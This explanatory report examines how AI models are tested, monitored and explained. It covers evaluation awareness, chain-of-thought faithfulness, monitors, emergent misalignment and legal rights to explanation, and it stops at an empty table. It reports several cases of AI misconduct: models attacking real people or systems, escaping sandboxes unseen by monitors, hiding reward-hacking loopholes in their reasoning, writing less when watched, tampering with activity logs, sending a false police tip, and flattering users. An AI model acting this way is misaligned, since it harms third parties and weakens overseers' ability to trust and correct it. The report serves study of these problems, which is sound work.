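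Anthropic tried to measure how often awareness of being tested affected Mythos 5.2's behaviour. An automated investigator examined the model's activations as well as its text, and a second model judged whether there was an effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the results. The judge linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how the awareness changed those choices. It might make a model more careful because someone is watching, or less careful because no real person can get hurt.

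One can test whether a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being evaluated by changing only what it believes about its situation. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment, which the author calls very tentative, using a task designed to tempt a model into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2, the generally available counterpart of Mythos 5.2, took the forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of runs. When an extra line at the start stated that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 percent to 53 percent.

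Hsu and Arnesen's results seem to conflict with this. Agents' performance did not change significantly when they were told only that they were in an evaluation. It improved a great deal when they were correctly told what the evaluation was meant to measure, and worsened a great deal when that description was wrong. The two findings may fit together, because peralice's extra line mentioned behaviour and so hinted at the purpose of the test. If so, what a model thinks a test is for matters more than whether it suspects a test. For example, an agent may break into a locked folder if it thinks the folder is a puzzle, but leave it alone if it thinks the folder is a test of obedience.

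This makes improvements hard to interpret. During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software developer, and newer models have since behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or greater awareness of the test. We would expect better scores in either case, so the scores can't show which explanation is right.

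Testers have responded by making their tests more realistic. AISI built a tool that simulates how a company would really use a model, and Souly and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. They found no confirmed sabotage. In later tests of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, neither model attempted sabotage spontaneously, but AISI could not rule out that awareness of the test had changed their behavior. More capable models will also be better at detecting simulations, so testers have to keep improving the simulations to keep them equally convincing.

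Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside testers therefore need access to models' internals. With that access, they can look for awareness that a model doesn't put into words, and adjust its activations to see whether its behavior changes. But these tests can't replace knowledge of how the model works, because they rely on a little of that knowledge themselves.

### What testing has caught

Testing is still useful, because a failed test is much stronger evidence than a passed one. When a model does something dangerous in a test, people know it can do so, whatever the cause. AISI's testers look for "universal jailbreaks", general ways of getting round a model's safety rules, and they have found ways past the safeguards of every system they tested. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement, reports that the time they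 needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, about a 40-fold increase. Companies can strengthen a safeguard, and testers can measure the difference, even if nobody knows how the model recognises a forbidden request.

Tests also turn up faults nobody was looking for. AISI found models cheating across its evaluations of what they can do. In one case, a cybersecurity exercise was impossible to solve because testers had set it up wrongly. The model wrote a program and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own testing system. This set off a security alert but did no damage. If AISI had looked only at the score, it would have seen a failed cybersecurity exercise and missed the more important finding, that the model had tried to break into its system.

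Discoveries like this have changed companies' estimates of risk. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". Anthropic said incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

A model that misbehaves in a test might do so because it believes nothing in the test is real, and some of its defenders would then discount the result. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* notes that the experts AISI interviewed for a May 2026 report disagreed about how much tests that tempt a model to misbehave can prove. The July incident is a good reason not to discount such tests, because Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulations when they were real people.

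A model can pass its tests and still have faults. Developers have to release a model at some point, and users have found faults within days in models that passed their pre-release tests.

### Asking the model

If the doctor asks the clinic's model why it marked a message as routine, it will produce a sensible explanation, perhaps that the patient was mainly asking about a prescription and reported no severe symptoms. The model generates this explanation the same way it generates any other text, and training has rewarded it for text that people find convincing. A faithful explanation would name the factors that actually produced the label.

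There is more reason to think a chain of thought is faithful than an explanation written afterwards, because it comes before the answer and can influence it. But it may still omit factors that affected the answer. Researchers can test for this by adding a factor to the prompt and, if it changes the answer, checking whether the chain of thought mentions it.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues added cues to prompts and checked whether the models' explanations mentioned them. In one version, the prompt included several worked multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always "A". In another, the user suggested a wrong answer. The models of the time, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, often followed the cue and wrote step-by-step arguments for the wrong answers. Their accuracy fell by up to 36 percentage points. Turpin and colleagues read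 426 of the explanations that supported such an answer, and only one mentioned the cue.

Those models had not had much training in reasoning. Two years later, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models that had. They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 each question twice, once without a hint and once with one. The six kinds of hint included a user's remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and hidden data that gave the answer away. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint was probably the reason, so a faithful chain of thought should have mentioned it. Claude's mentioned it 25 percent of the time and R1's 39 percent.

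Claude's chains of thought tended to be longer when they left out the hint than when they mentioned it, and both models' chains of thought were less faithful on harder questions. Chen and colleagues also trained models on tasks with a deliberate loophole, in which choosing a marked wrong answer earned the reward. The models learned to use the loophole more than 99 percent of the time, but in five of the six setups their reasoning mentioned it in less than 2 percent of cases, so a developer who read only that reasoning would have had almost no warning.

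Planted hints are artificial, and models seem to do better without them. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether it is shorter. A model that answers "yes" to both, with a plausible argument each time, can't be reporting its real reasons both times. They found such contradictions in 13 percent of pairs for GPT-4o mini but in only 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned first. Chen and colleagues had found that the same Claude model did not mention three in four hints, so a model's measured faithfulness evidently depends heavily on the test used.

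Evidence from 2026 is less clear-cut but closer to real work. AISI recreated the July incident to find out why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model frequently gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper reports similar results in models from other companies. It advises testers to treat harmful behaviour as evidence of a fault even when the model says in its reasoning that the situation is a simulation.

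A model's explanation can mislead even a careful reader, as happened to peralice. An automatic grader had marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating. After reading what the model wrote about them, peralice thought the grader had made mistakes. But the numbers the model gave for its solutions differed from the ones in its code.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A model can give a false explanation without any motive to deceive. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how features in Claude 3.5 Haiku influence one another when it adds 36 and 59, and finds two parallel routes. One estimates the rough size of the sum. The other works out the last digit, using the fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5.

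Together, the estimate and the last digit determine the sum without carrying. If the estimate is 88 to 97 and the last digit is 5, for example, the sum must be 95.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method gives the right answer, but Claude hadn't used it. The mismatch probably arose because Claude learned to explain addition from people's explanations, while training separately shaped its own method by rewarding right answers. People do something similar when they explain why they chose a face they didn't actually choose.

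This hardly matters for sums, because anyone can check them, but it could matter a great deal in the clinic. A model trained on many medical textbooks can explain how a nurse ought to sort messages, and it will give that explanation even if it sorts them by their opening lines. The explanation would reassure the doctor, although it describes a procedure the model doesn't use.

### Can a model observe itself at all?

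The addition case leaves open whether models ever have access to their own internal states. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, published in October 2025. Because a model can talk fluently about its "thoughts" just by imitating people, Lindsey needed a case where he knew the right answer and the model couldn't have got it from the text.

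So he put a thought there himself, by recording the activations that went with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and later adding that pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. He then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. In the successful cases, the model reported something unusual before it had written anything related to the concept, so it couldn't have worked out the answer by reading its own words.

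Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, but they succeeded only about 20 percent of the time, even when the injection was at the most favourable strength and place in the network. The models missed injections that were too weak and gave confused answers when they were too strong. In 100 trials without an injection, Opus 4.1 never reported one. By the rule of three, its false alarm rate was probably below 3 percent.

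Such a model provides strong evidence when it answers "yes" but very little when it answers "no", which is the answer people usually hope for when they ask whether a model has a hidden goal. If Lindsey injects a concept in half of all trials and the model reports nothing, the chance that he injected one falls only from 50 percent to about 44 percent.

In another experiment, Lindsey forced an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to write it. Normally the model called it an accident. But if he also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activations, it often accepted the word as intended and gave a reason for it. The model was apparently checking its earlier activations to decide what it had meant, which is a real form of self-observation, but the reason it gave was still made up. These experiments are over a year old, and newer models may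 do better, but naming one strong, artificial pattern falls far short of reliably explaining why a patient's message was classified as routine.

### Reasoning that has to be on the page

The best defence of chains of thought doesn't depend on their being complete. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, argues that faithfulness isn't necessary for most practical purposes. A person or program that reads the text to stop harm only needs to find signs of trouble, not everything that influenced the model.

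Chains of thought have often contained those signs. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had one model monitor another that was learning to cheat on programming tasks. The monitor caught about 95 percent of the cheating when it could read the chain of thought and about 60 percent when it saw only the actions. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports the same advantage across a wider set of tests, and finds that longer chains of thought usually reveal more.

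Reading a model's written reasoning should work on hard tasks because the model's layers allow only a limited number of steps for each token. For a long calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, which makes the text part of the mechanism. Chen and colleagues used hints that were easy to follow without writing anything. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, ran a similar test with hints that took real work to use, and the models' reasoning nearly always showed that they had used the hints.

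How much protection this gives depends on how much a model can do without writing, and that amount is growing. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, reports AISI's finding that, without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model managed problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave content out in real use.

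Watching a model's actions alone is a weak replacement for knowing how it works. In another AISI experiment, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but couldn't read their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts by Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor also caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated actions.

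Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, that some properties monitors rely on are weakening faster than the researchers expected. For now, the models' written reasoning still helps monitors. 凤凰网科技 also reports that when OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their own activity, they openly described it in their reasoning. But OpenAI has found that agents write noticeably less once they know a monitor is reading.

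That would weaken tests as well, because testers learn about evaluation awareness largely by reading what models write. Mythos 5.2 wrote that it might be in a test, so AISI could count the runs in which it considered this. A later model that recognised the same test without writing about it would get a lower figure, and its good behaviour would be harder to interpret.

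## Has anyone been harmed because a model's behaviour was unexplained?

Language models have behaved in ways their makers didn't expect, sometimes in front of millions of people, but no public case clearly shows harm that could have been prevented only by understanding how the model produced the behaviour. In the best-documented cases, stricter permissions, closer monitoring or earlier disclosure would probably have been enough to prevent harm. The strongest evidence that opacity itself matters comes from laboratory experiments where training changed models in ways that surprised even specialists.

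One way to judge a case is to ask what would have prevented the harm or ended it sooner. Suppose the clinic's model marks an urgent message as routine and the patient has a heart attack. If a nurse reading every message within the hour would have caught the mistake, the problem was a lack of monitoring. If the supplier knew that new web forms caused the model to make errors and didn't tell the clinic, the problem was a lack of disclosure. Opacity made the difference only if the clinic and the supplier had both taken reasonable precautions, and someone who knew that the model relies on a message's opening lines would still have predicted the mistake.

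After almost any single event, people can identify a simple rule that would have prevented it, so it also matters whether anyone could reasonably have thought of that rule beforehand.

### The flattering update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

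OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail what went wrong. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of what ChatGPT remembered about each user, and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

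The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests. In a trial comparing it with the old version, the small number of users who received the update seemed to like it. But people often like flattery, so the trial was biased towards the fault it should have caught, and a larger trial would have been just as biased. None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed this against the good results and launched the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

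By Sunday, two days after the release, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could fix the problem this quickly without knowing how the model came to flatter users, because it had kept a version that behaved better.

A test for sycophancy would probably have prevented the launch. Researchers had known about the problem for years, and OpenAI had discussed it in connection with GPT-4o, so the need for a test could have been foreseen. The company has since added such tests and said that doubts about a model's behaviour could block a launch even when its metrics are good.

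Knowing the mechanism might still have helped the expert testers, who had a vague impression to set against favourable figures. They would have had a much better argument for delay if a colleague could have shown that the update had strengthened something like a flattering character inside the model.

OpenAI also called its explanation of the cause an early assessment. To confirm it without looking inside the model, the company could retrain GPT-4o with different combinations of the changes. Each combination would need its own training run, and the number of combinations rises from eight for three changes to 1,024 for ten.

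The most serious claims about GPT-4o don't depend on this update. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had killed himself two weeks before the update was released, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him over several months, and that the conversations continued even though OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denies responsibility. If the parents are right, OpenAI's monitoring had already detected the danger, and acting on the warnings was more important than explaining the model.

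### A false tip to the police

At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one page had a form for tips. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), citing Anthropic, reports that the website didn't contain a description.

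The tip was marked as spam and never reached the homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered it on September 28, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police on October 7, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic's report gives October 8. The police called the delay unacceptable.

The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In other cases, Claude models ran commands on a university's server and took data from a state agency's database without paying the fee. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. It told the agencies involved and briefed the White House. It also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Fortune's *After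 Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) adds that the company is changing its training to make further misbehaviour less likely.

A rule against submitting forms would have stopped the tip, and better monitoring would have revealed it in hours or days. Neither measure requires knowledge of Claude's internals. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive, but it hadn't ruled out submitting forms. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, reports that Anthropic thinks clearer limits in its instructions might have prevented some of the failures. The company adds that people give models ambiguous tasks every day.

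A list of forbidden actions has the same weakness as a list of tests, because someone has to think of each item. Anthropic could have avoided this by allowing the model only to read pages, which would have ruled out even actions nobody had imagined. That restriction is reasonable in a test but much less practical for customers who pay for an agent because it can fill in forms.

The reason Claude sent the tip matters to those customers. Anthropic says the model seems only to have been producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone, but that further analysis may change the company's view of the cases. Clearer information about Claude's surroundings could prevent similar mistakes if it didn't register that the form led to real police officers, but would do little if it did and went ahead anyway.

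Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in its report "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task as given. This usefully describes a pattern but doesn't explain why the model keeps going in one case and stops in another. Until someone can explain that, Anthropic has to rely on barriers around the model. It has built tools that blocked all the reported cases when it tried them, but that result would be expected because the tools were built after the events. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another barrier, a program that watches for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them before they take effect and alerts a person.

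### Bad code and broad malice

Experiments can show what training does to a model when nobody has made a mistake with permissions or monitoring. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. The examples didn't discuss ethics, politics or AI.

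Betley and colleagues then asked the model about other subjects, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight questions they had selected, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, in some cases saying that AI should enslave humanity. On a broader set of questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 percent. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

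*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes in its summary of the experiment that the effect did not appear when the examples presented the same kind of code as educational, so the insecure code alone doesn't explain the change. The change seems to depend on what the examples imply about the character of an assistant who would write them.

People often call a result predictable once they know it, so Betley and colleagues surveyed AI safety researchers before publishing. They mixed the real findings into a long list of possible ones and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real findings as highly surprising, especially the hostility to humans. This is better evidence than most that nobody foresaw an effect, although rating a finding as surprising isn't quite the same as failing to predict it.

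A few months later, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) partly explained the effect from the model's internals. The paper first showed that training on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance had the same effect as training on bad code. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o was asked for quick ways to make money, and its suggestions included robbing a bank.

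They then compared GPT-4o's activations before and after the training, using a method that breaks activations into features, which are patterns that stand for something recognisable. Out of 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most and changed each one directly. They found ten that each made the original GPT-4o malicious when strengthened and made the retrained models less malicious when weakened. The feature with the strongest effect, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", responds in ordinary text mainly to the words of morally questionable characters.

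They explain that the model first learned from human writing to imitate many kinds of people, including villains. Further training on bad advice strengthens whatever makes bad advice more likely, and imitating a villain does. The model then also becomes more likely to express a villain's opinions about money, power and human beings.

This experiment provides the strongest case for counting opacity as a cause of harm under the preventability test. Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad examples in sets of 6,000. Malicious answers appeared when a quarter of the health advice was wrong or three quarters of the code was insecure. But the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active at 5 percent, or 300 bad examples, when the model still scored zero on the test for malicious answers. Someone monitoring that feature would have had a warning they couldn't get from the answers.

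The researchers knew which feature to watch, though, because they had already found the problem by asking the model questions. They say this was a fairly easy case, with a known and obvious fault and only a short period of training to examine. When they looked for features without using their test questions, the toxic persona and three related features were still among the 100 that had risen most, so someone reading the list might have spotted them. Nobody has yet shown that checking such a list would reveal a fault no one suspected.

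No one seems to have been hurt by emergent misalignment outside a laboratory either. But companies do train models further on their own records. If the clinic trained its model on 6,000 old replies to patients, and a quarter of them contained subtly outdated advice, the conditions would be close to those in which Wang and colleagues saw the effect. They also found that training on only about 120 examples of secure code almost completely restored a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, but the clinic would have to know that its model needed such a remedy.

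### Traits that pass through numbers

Checking training data for problems, such as bad advice in a clinic's old replies, doesn't always work. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues told a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only answers that were correctly formatted lists of numbers, and trained a second copy of the original model on 10,000 of them. This copy named the owl more than 60 percent of the time when asked for its favourite animal, up from 12 percent before this training.

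Harmful tendencies spread from one model to another in the same way. Cloud and colleagues started with a model that had become malicious after training on insecure code, and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from the lists it generated. A model trained on the remaining numbers still gave malicious answers to nearly 10 percent of their questions, compared with less than 1 percent for a model trained on an ordinary model's numbers.

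The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different origins. This suggests the numbers don't contain a hidden message about owls that any reader could decode. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why a shared origin matters.

Call the original model the base and the model that writes the numbers the teacher. Let d be the list of small changes in weights that turned the base into the teacher. Let J be a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the base's by about Jd. Now a student, which starts as an exact copy of the base, takes one small training step to imitate the teacher. The calculus of training gives the direction of that step as s = JᵀJd, where Jᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. To see whether s points towards the teacher, multiply the matching entries of d and s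 and add up the results:

d · s = |Jd|²

The right-hand side is a square, so it can't be negative. So whenever the two models' outputs differ, the student moves at least partly towards the teacher's weights, whatever the text is about. If the student had started from different weights, d would no longer point from the student's weights to the teacher's, and the argument would fail.

The theorem covers a single small training step. Real training takes thousands, and the theorem doesn't predict which traits will come through strongly. It does lead to a practical rule against training a model on text from a closely related model that may have a fault. A developer can follow this rule without reading activations, if the supplier of the text discloses which model wrote it. But before anyone understood this, a careful developer would have filtered the data, found nothing wrong and trained on it.

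### Harm without technical opacity

Some of the most notorious failures had causes that people could find without understanding how the model worked. On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Adolf Hitler and made antisemitic remarks in public posts on the social network X. xAI traced this to a change in the instructions that its software added to each request. The changed instructions, which were in force for about 16 hours, told Grok, among other things, not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. xAI said the underlying model had not changed.

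Grok's engineers found the lines responsible by experimenting with the instructions, and then deleted them. The doctor could use the same method to find which paragraph caused her model to mislabel a message. Testing the instructions on a few hundred hostile posts before using them would very likely have exposed the problem. Opacity played a small part, because nobody could have worked out from those lines exactly how far Grok would go, but anyone could see that they were risky.

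The British Post Office did far greater harm with software that engineers could explain. From 1999 its branches used Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Horizon sometimes showed money as missing when it wasn't. In one branch in 2015, the screen froze while the sub-postmaster, the self-employed person running the branch, was recording a transfer of £8,000. When the sub-postmaster pressed the key again, Horizon recorded the transfer four times, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

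The Post Office insisted that Horizon was reliable, demanded that sub-postmasters make up the shortfalls and prosecuted many of them. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon. Some went to prison, many lost their homes or savings, and the public inquiry reported in 2025 that at least 13 may have killed themselves. Fujitsu's staff kept records of known errors and could alter branch accounts remotely, but for years the Post Office denied or played down both facts. After sub-postmasters won access to the records in a civil case, the High Court found in 2019 that faults in Horizon could create false shortfalls. Parliament overturned most of the convictions in 2024.

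Disclosure would have prevented most of this. Horizon is therefore strong evidence that an institution can ruin people with a system its engineers understand, and that being able to explain a system does not protect people if its owner hides the explanation. It also suggests that opacity could make faults harder to prove. When the sub-postmasters finally obtained the error records, experts could show how particular faults made money seem to disappear. They might not have been able to do the same for a language model, even with access to its weights.

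### How much the record can reveal

Few cases are public, and most of what is known about them comes from the companies responsible. To their credit, OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed embarrassing faults, but they also chose what to look for and how to describe it. Bot Mutiny reports that Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a laboratory that studies AI oversight, told TechCrunch that Anthropic's disclosure underlines the need for independent verification. New laws require developers to report some serious incidents, but companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

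Even a company that searches hard can miss incidents. In July 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three in which Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this scan had missed a set of records containing a fourth break-in, from January. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

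Bad advice usually doesn't leave traces that a program can search for, as a break-in does with the address of an outside computer. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time of the flattering update. If the update led one in a million of them to stop taking a medicine or leave a job, that would be 500 people. Hardly any of them would have known that the model had changed that weekend, and nobody was counting such cases.

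## What are people owed when a model helps decide about them?

When a model helps decide something important about people, such as whether they can borrow money, European and American law often entitles them to the real reasons for the decision. Nobody can yet reliably give those reasons for a language model's part in a decision. A lender can avoid much of the problem by using the model only for work that people can check, but the law mostly leaves that choice to the lender.

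Someone whose bank refuses her a loan knows that something has happened to her, unlike most users of the flattering version of ChatGPT, but she may have no idea why. Even if the bank is right that she wouldn't have repaid the loan, she may have a fair complaint, because she can't tell what to do differently next time.

### Planning and contesting

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2021) argues in *The Right to Explanation* that people need explanations to practice what she calls informed self-advocacy, which means looking after one's own interests within an institution's rules. People need to know the rules to plan, for example by getting the qualifications a job requires. They also need to know the grounds for a decision to be able to contest it.

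Vredenburgh argues for this right only when decisions are made by powerful institutions that people can't reasonably avoid, such as welfare offices and many lenders. She also accepts that a right must protect an important interest better than the alternatives would, and impose only burdens that everyone involved could reasonably accept.

One of her examples is a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to rate its teachers. Officials used the ratings when deciding whom to fire, and the teachers could find nobody to explain them. Sarah Bax, who taught mathematics there, asked how officials could justify judging people by a measure they could not explain. The model was proprietary as well as complex, so secrecy was part of the problem.

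A fair procedure with a right of appeal might be enough, even without an explanation. A student who thinks her exam mark is too low can ask for a second examiner, who doesn't need to know why the first one marked her down. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases people have no right to most kinds of explanation. Elanor Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, thinks the explanations people want may be impossible to extract from automated systems, and would judge the systems by their outcomes. For a bank, that could mean checking how many good borrowers it refuses and whether they come mainly from one group.

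Vredenburgh replies with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013. Every employer gave him a personality test and then rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. A right of appeal does little for people who don't know they have grounds to use it. Most applicants don't have a lawyer for a father, and many would have had no friend to tell them their score.

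Behm's case shows that people need some information before they can appeal, but perhaps not much. An Australian government program looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's income evenly across the year. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when she had rightly claimed benefits. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct mistakes without learning how the program had handled their own case.

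Vredenburgh therefore defends mostly a right to know the general rules and the reasons for them, with free expert help in using them. Disclosing the rules was possible in Australia because someone had written the formula. A language model that sorts applicants may follow no rule that anyone could publish.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

European law comes closest to the right Vredenburgh wants. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation.

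In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on February 27, 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people are entitled to an explanation of how an automated decision about them was made. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet that rated her a poor risk. Yet the information the agency later gave her suggested that her credit was very good. The agency explained only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight.

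The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A company can't refuse to explain on the grounds that its system is complicated. It also can't just hand over a formula or list every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible. It may be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed if their data had been different. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it has to show that information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

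The word "actually" is important for language models because an explanation that merely sounds plausible doesn't meet the standard, however clearly the company writes it. The judgment also works better against secrecy than against technical opacity, since a judge can order a company to reveal only what it knows. On a strict reading, a company breaks the law if it lets a system it can't explain make such decisions.

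The right covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but the CJEU has read that word broadly. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that a credit score counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

### Newer rights in Europe, older ones in America

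Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes using a high-risk system's output. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk, as the trade body Leaseurope notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where no other EU law already provides it, so the GDPR takes precedence where it gives people the same right.

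Article 86 has formally applied since August 2, 2026, along with most of the AI Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, kept that date for Article 86 but postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. For credit and the other uses that Article 86 covers, those rules now apply from December 2, 2027, so people probably can't rely on the right until then. Even then, the Act will generally cover a privately used system that was already on the market only if its design changes significantly. A bank that keeps its old system may therefore never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86.

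*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, calls for guidelines that would require companies to explain significant decisions without being asked.

US law gives people no general right to an explanation, but it has had a rule for credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses someone credit must give her the main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons have to be specific and accurate, so "You did not reach our minimum score" isn't enough. But the lender can name a factor, such as the length of her employment, without explaining how or why it counted against her.

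The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates consumer lending, applied this rule to opaque models in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). It told lenders they couldn't use a complex algorithm if this prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own model was no defence.

On May 12, 2025, the CFPB withdrew the circular along with 66 other guidance documents. One of the others, listed in Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025), had warned lenders against picking the nearest reason from a sample form. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) points out in *Federal Agency Interpretation* that the CFPB did not dispute the content of any of the documents, and withdrew them because its policy is now not to issue guidance. The withdrawal did not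 change the Act, so lenders still owe accurate reasons, but the CFPB has withdrawn the clearest official statement that opacity is no excuse.

### A refused loan

Suppose a woman applies for a loan, and a language model condenses her 40-page file into one page. The summary mentions two missed payments but leaves out a hospital letter confirming that she was in intensive care when they were due. A loan officer reads the summary and refuses the loan.

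| Rule | Does it apply? | What must the lender explain? | Could the explanation be faithful? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
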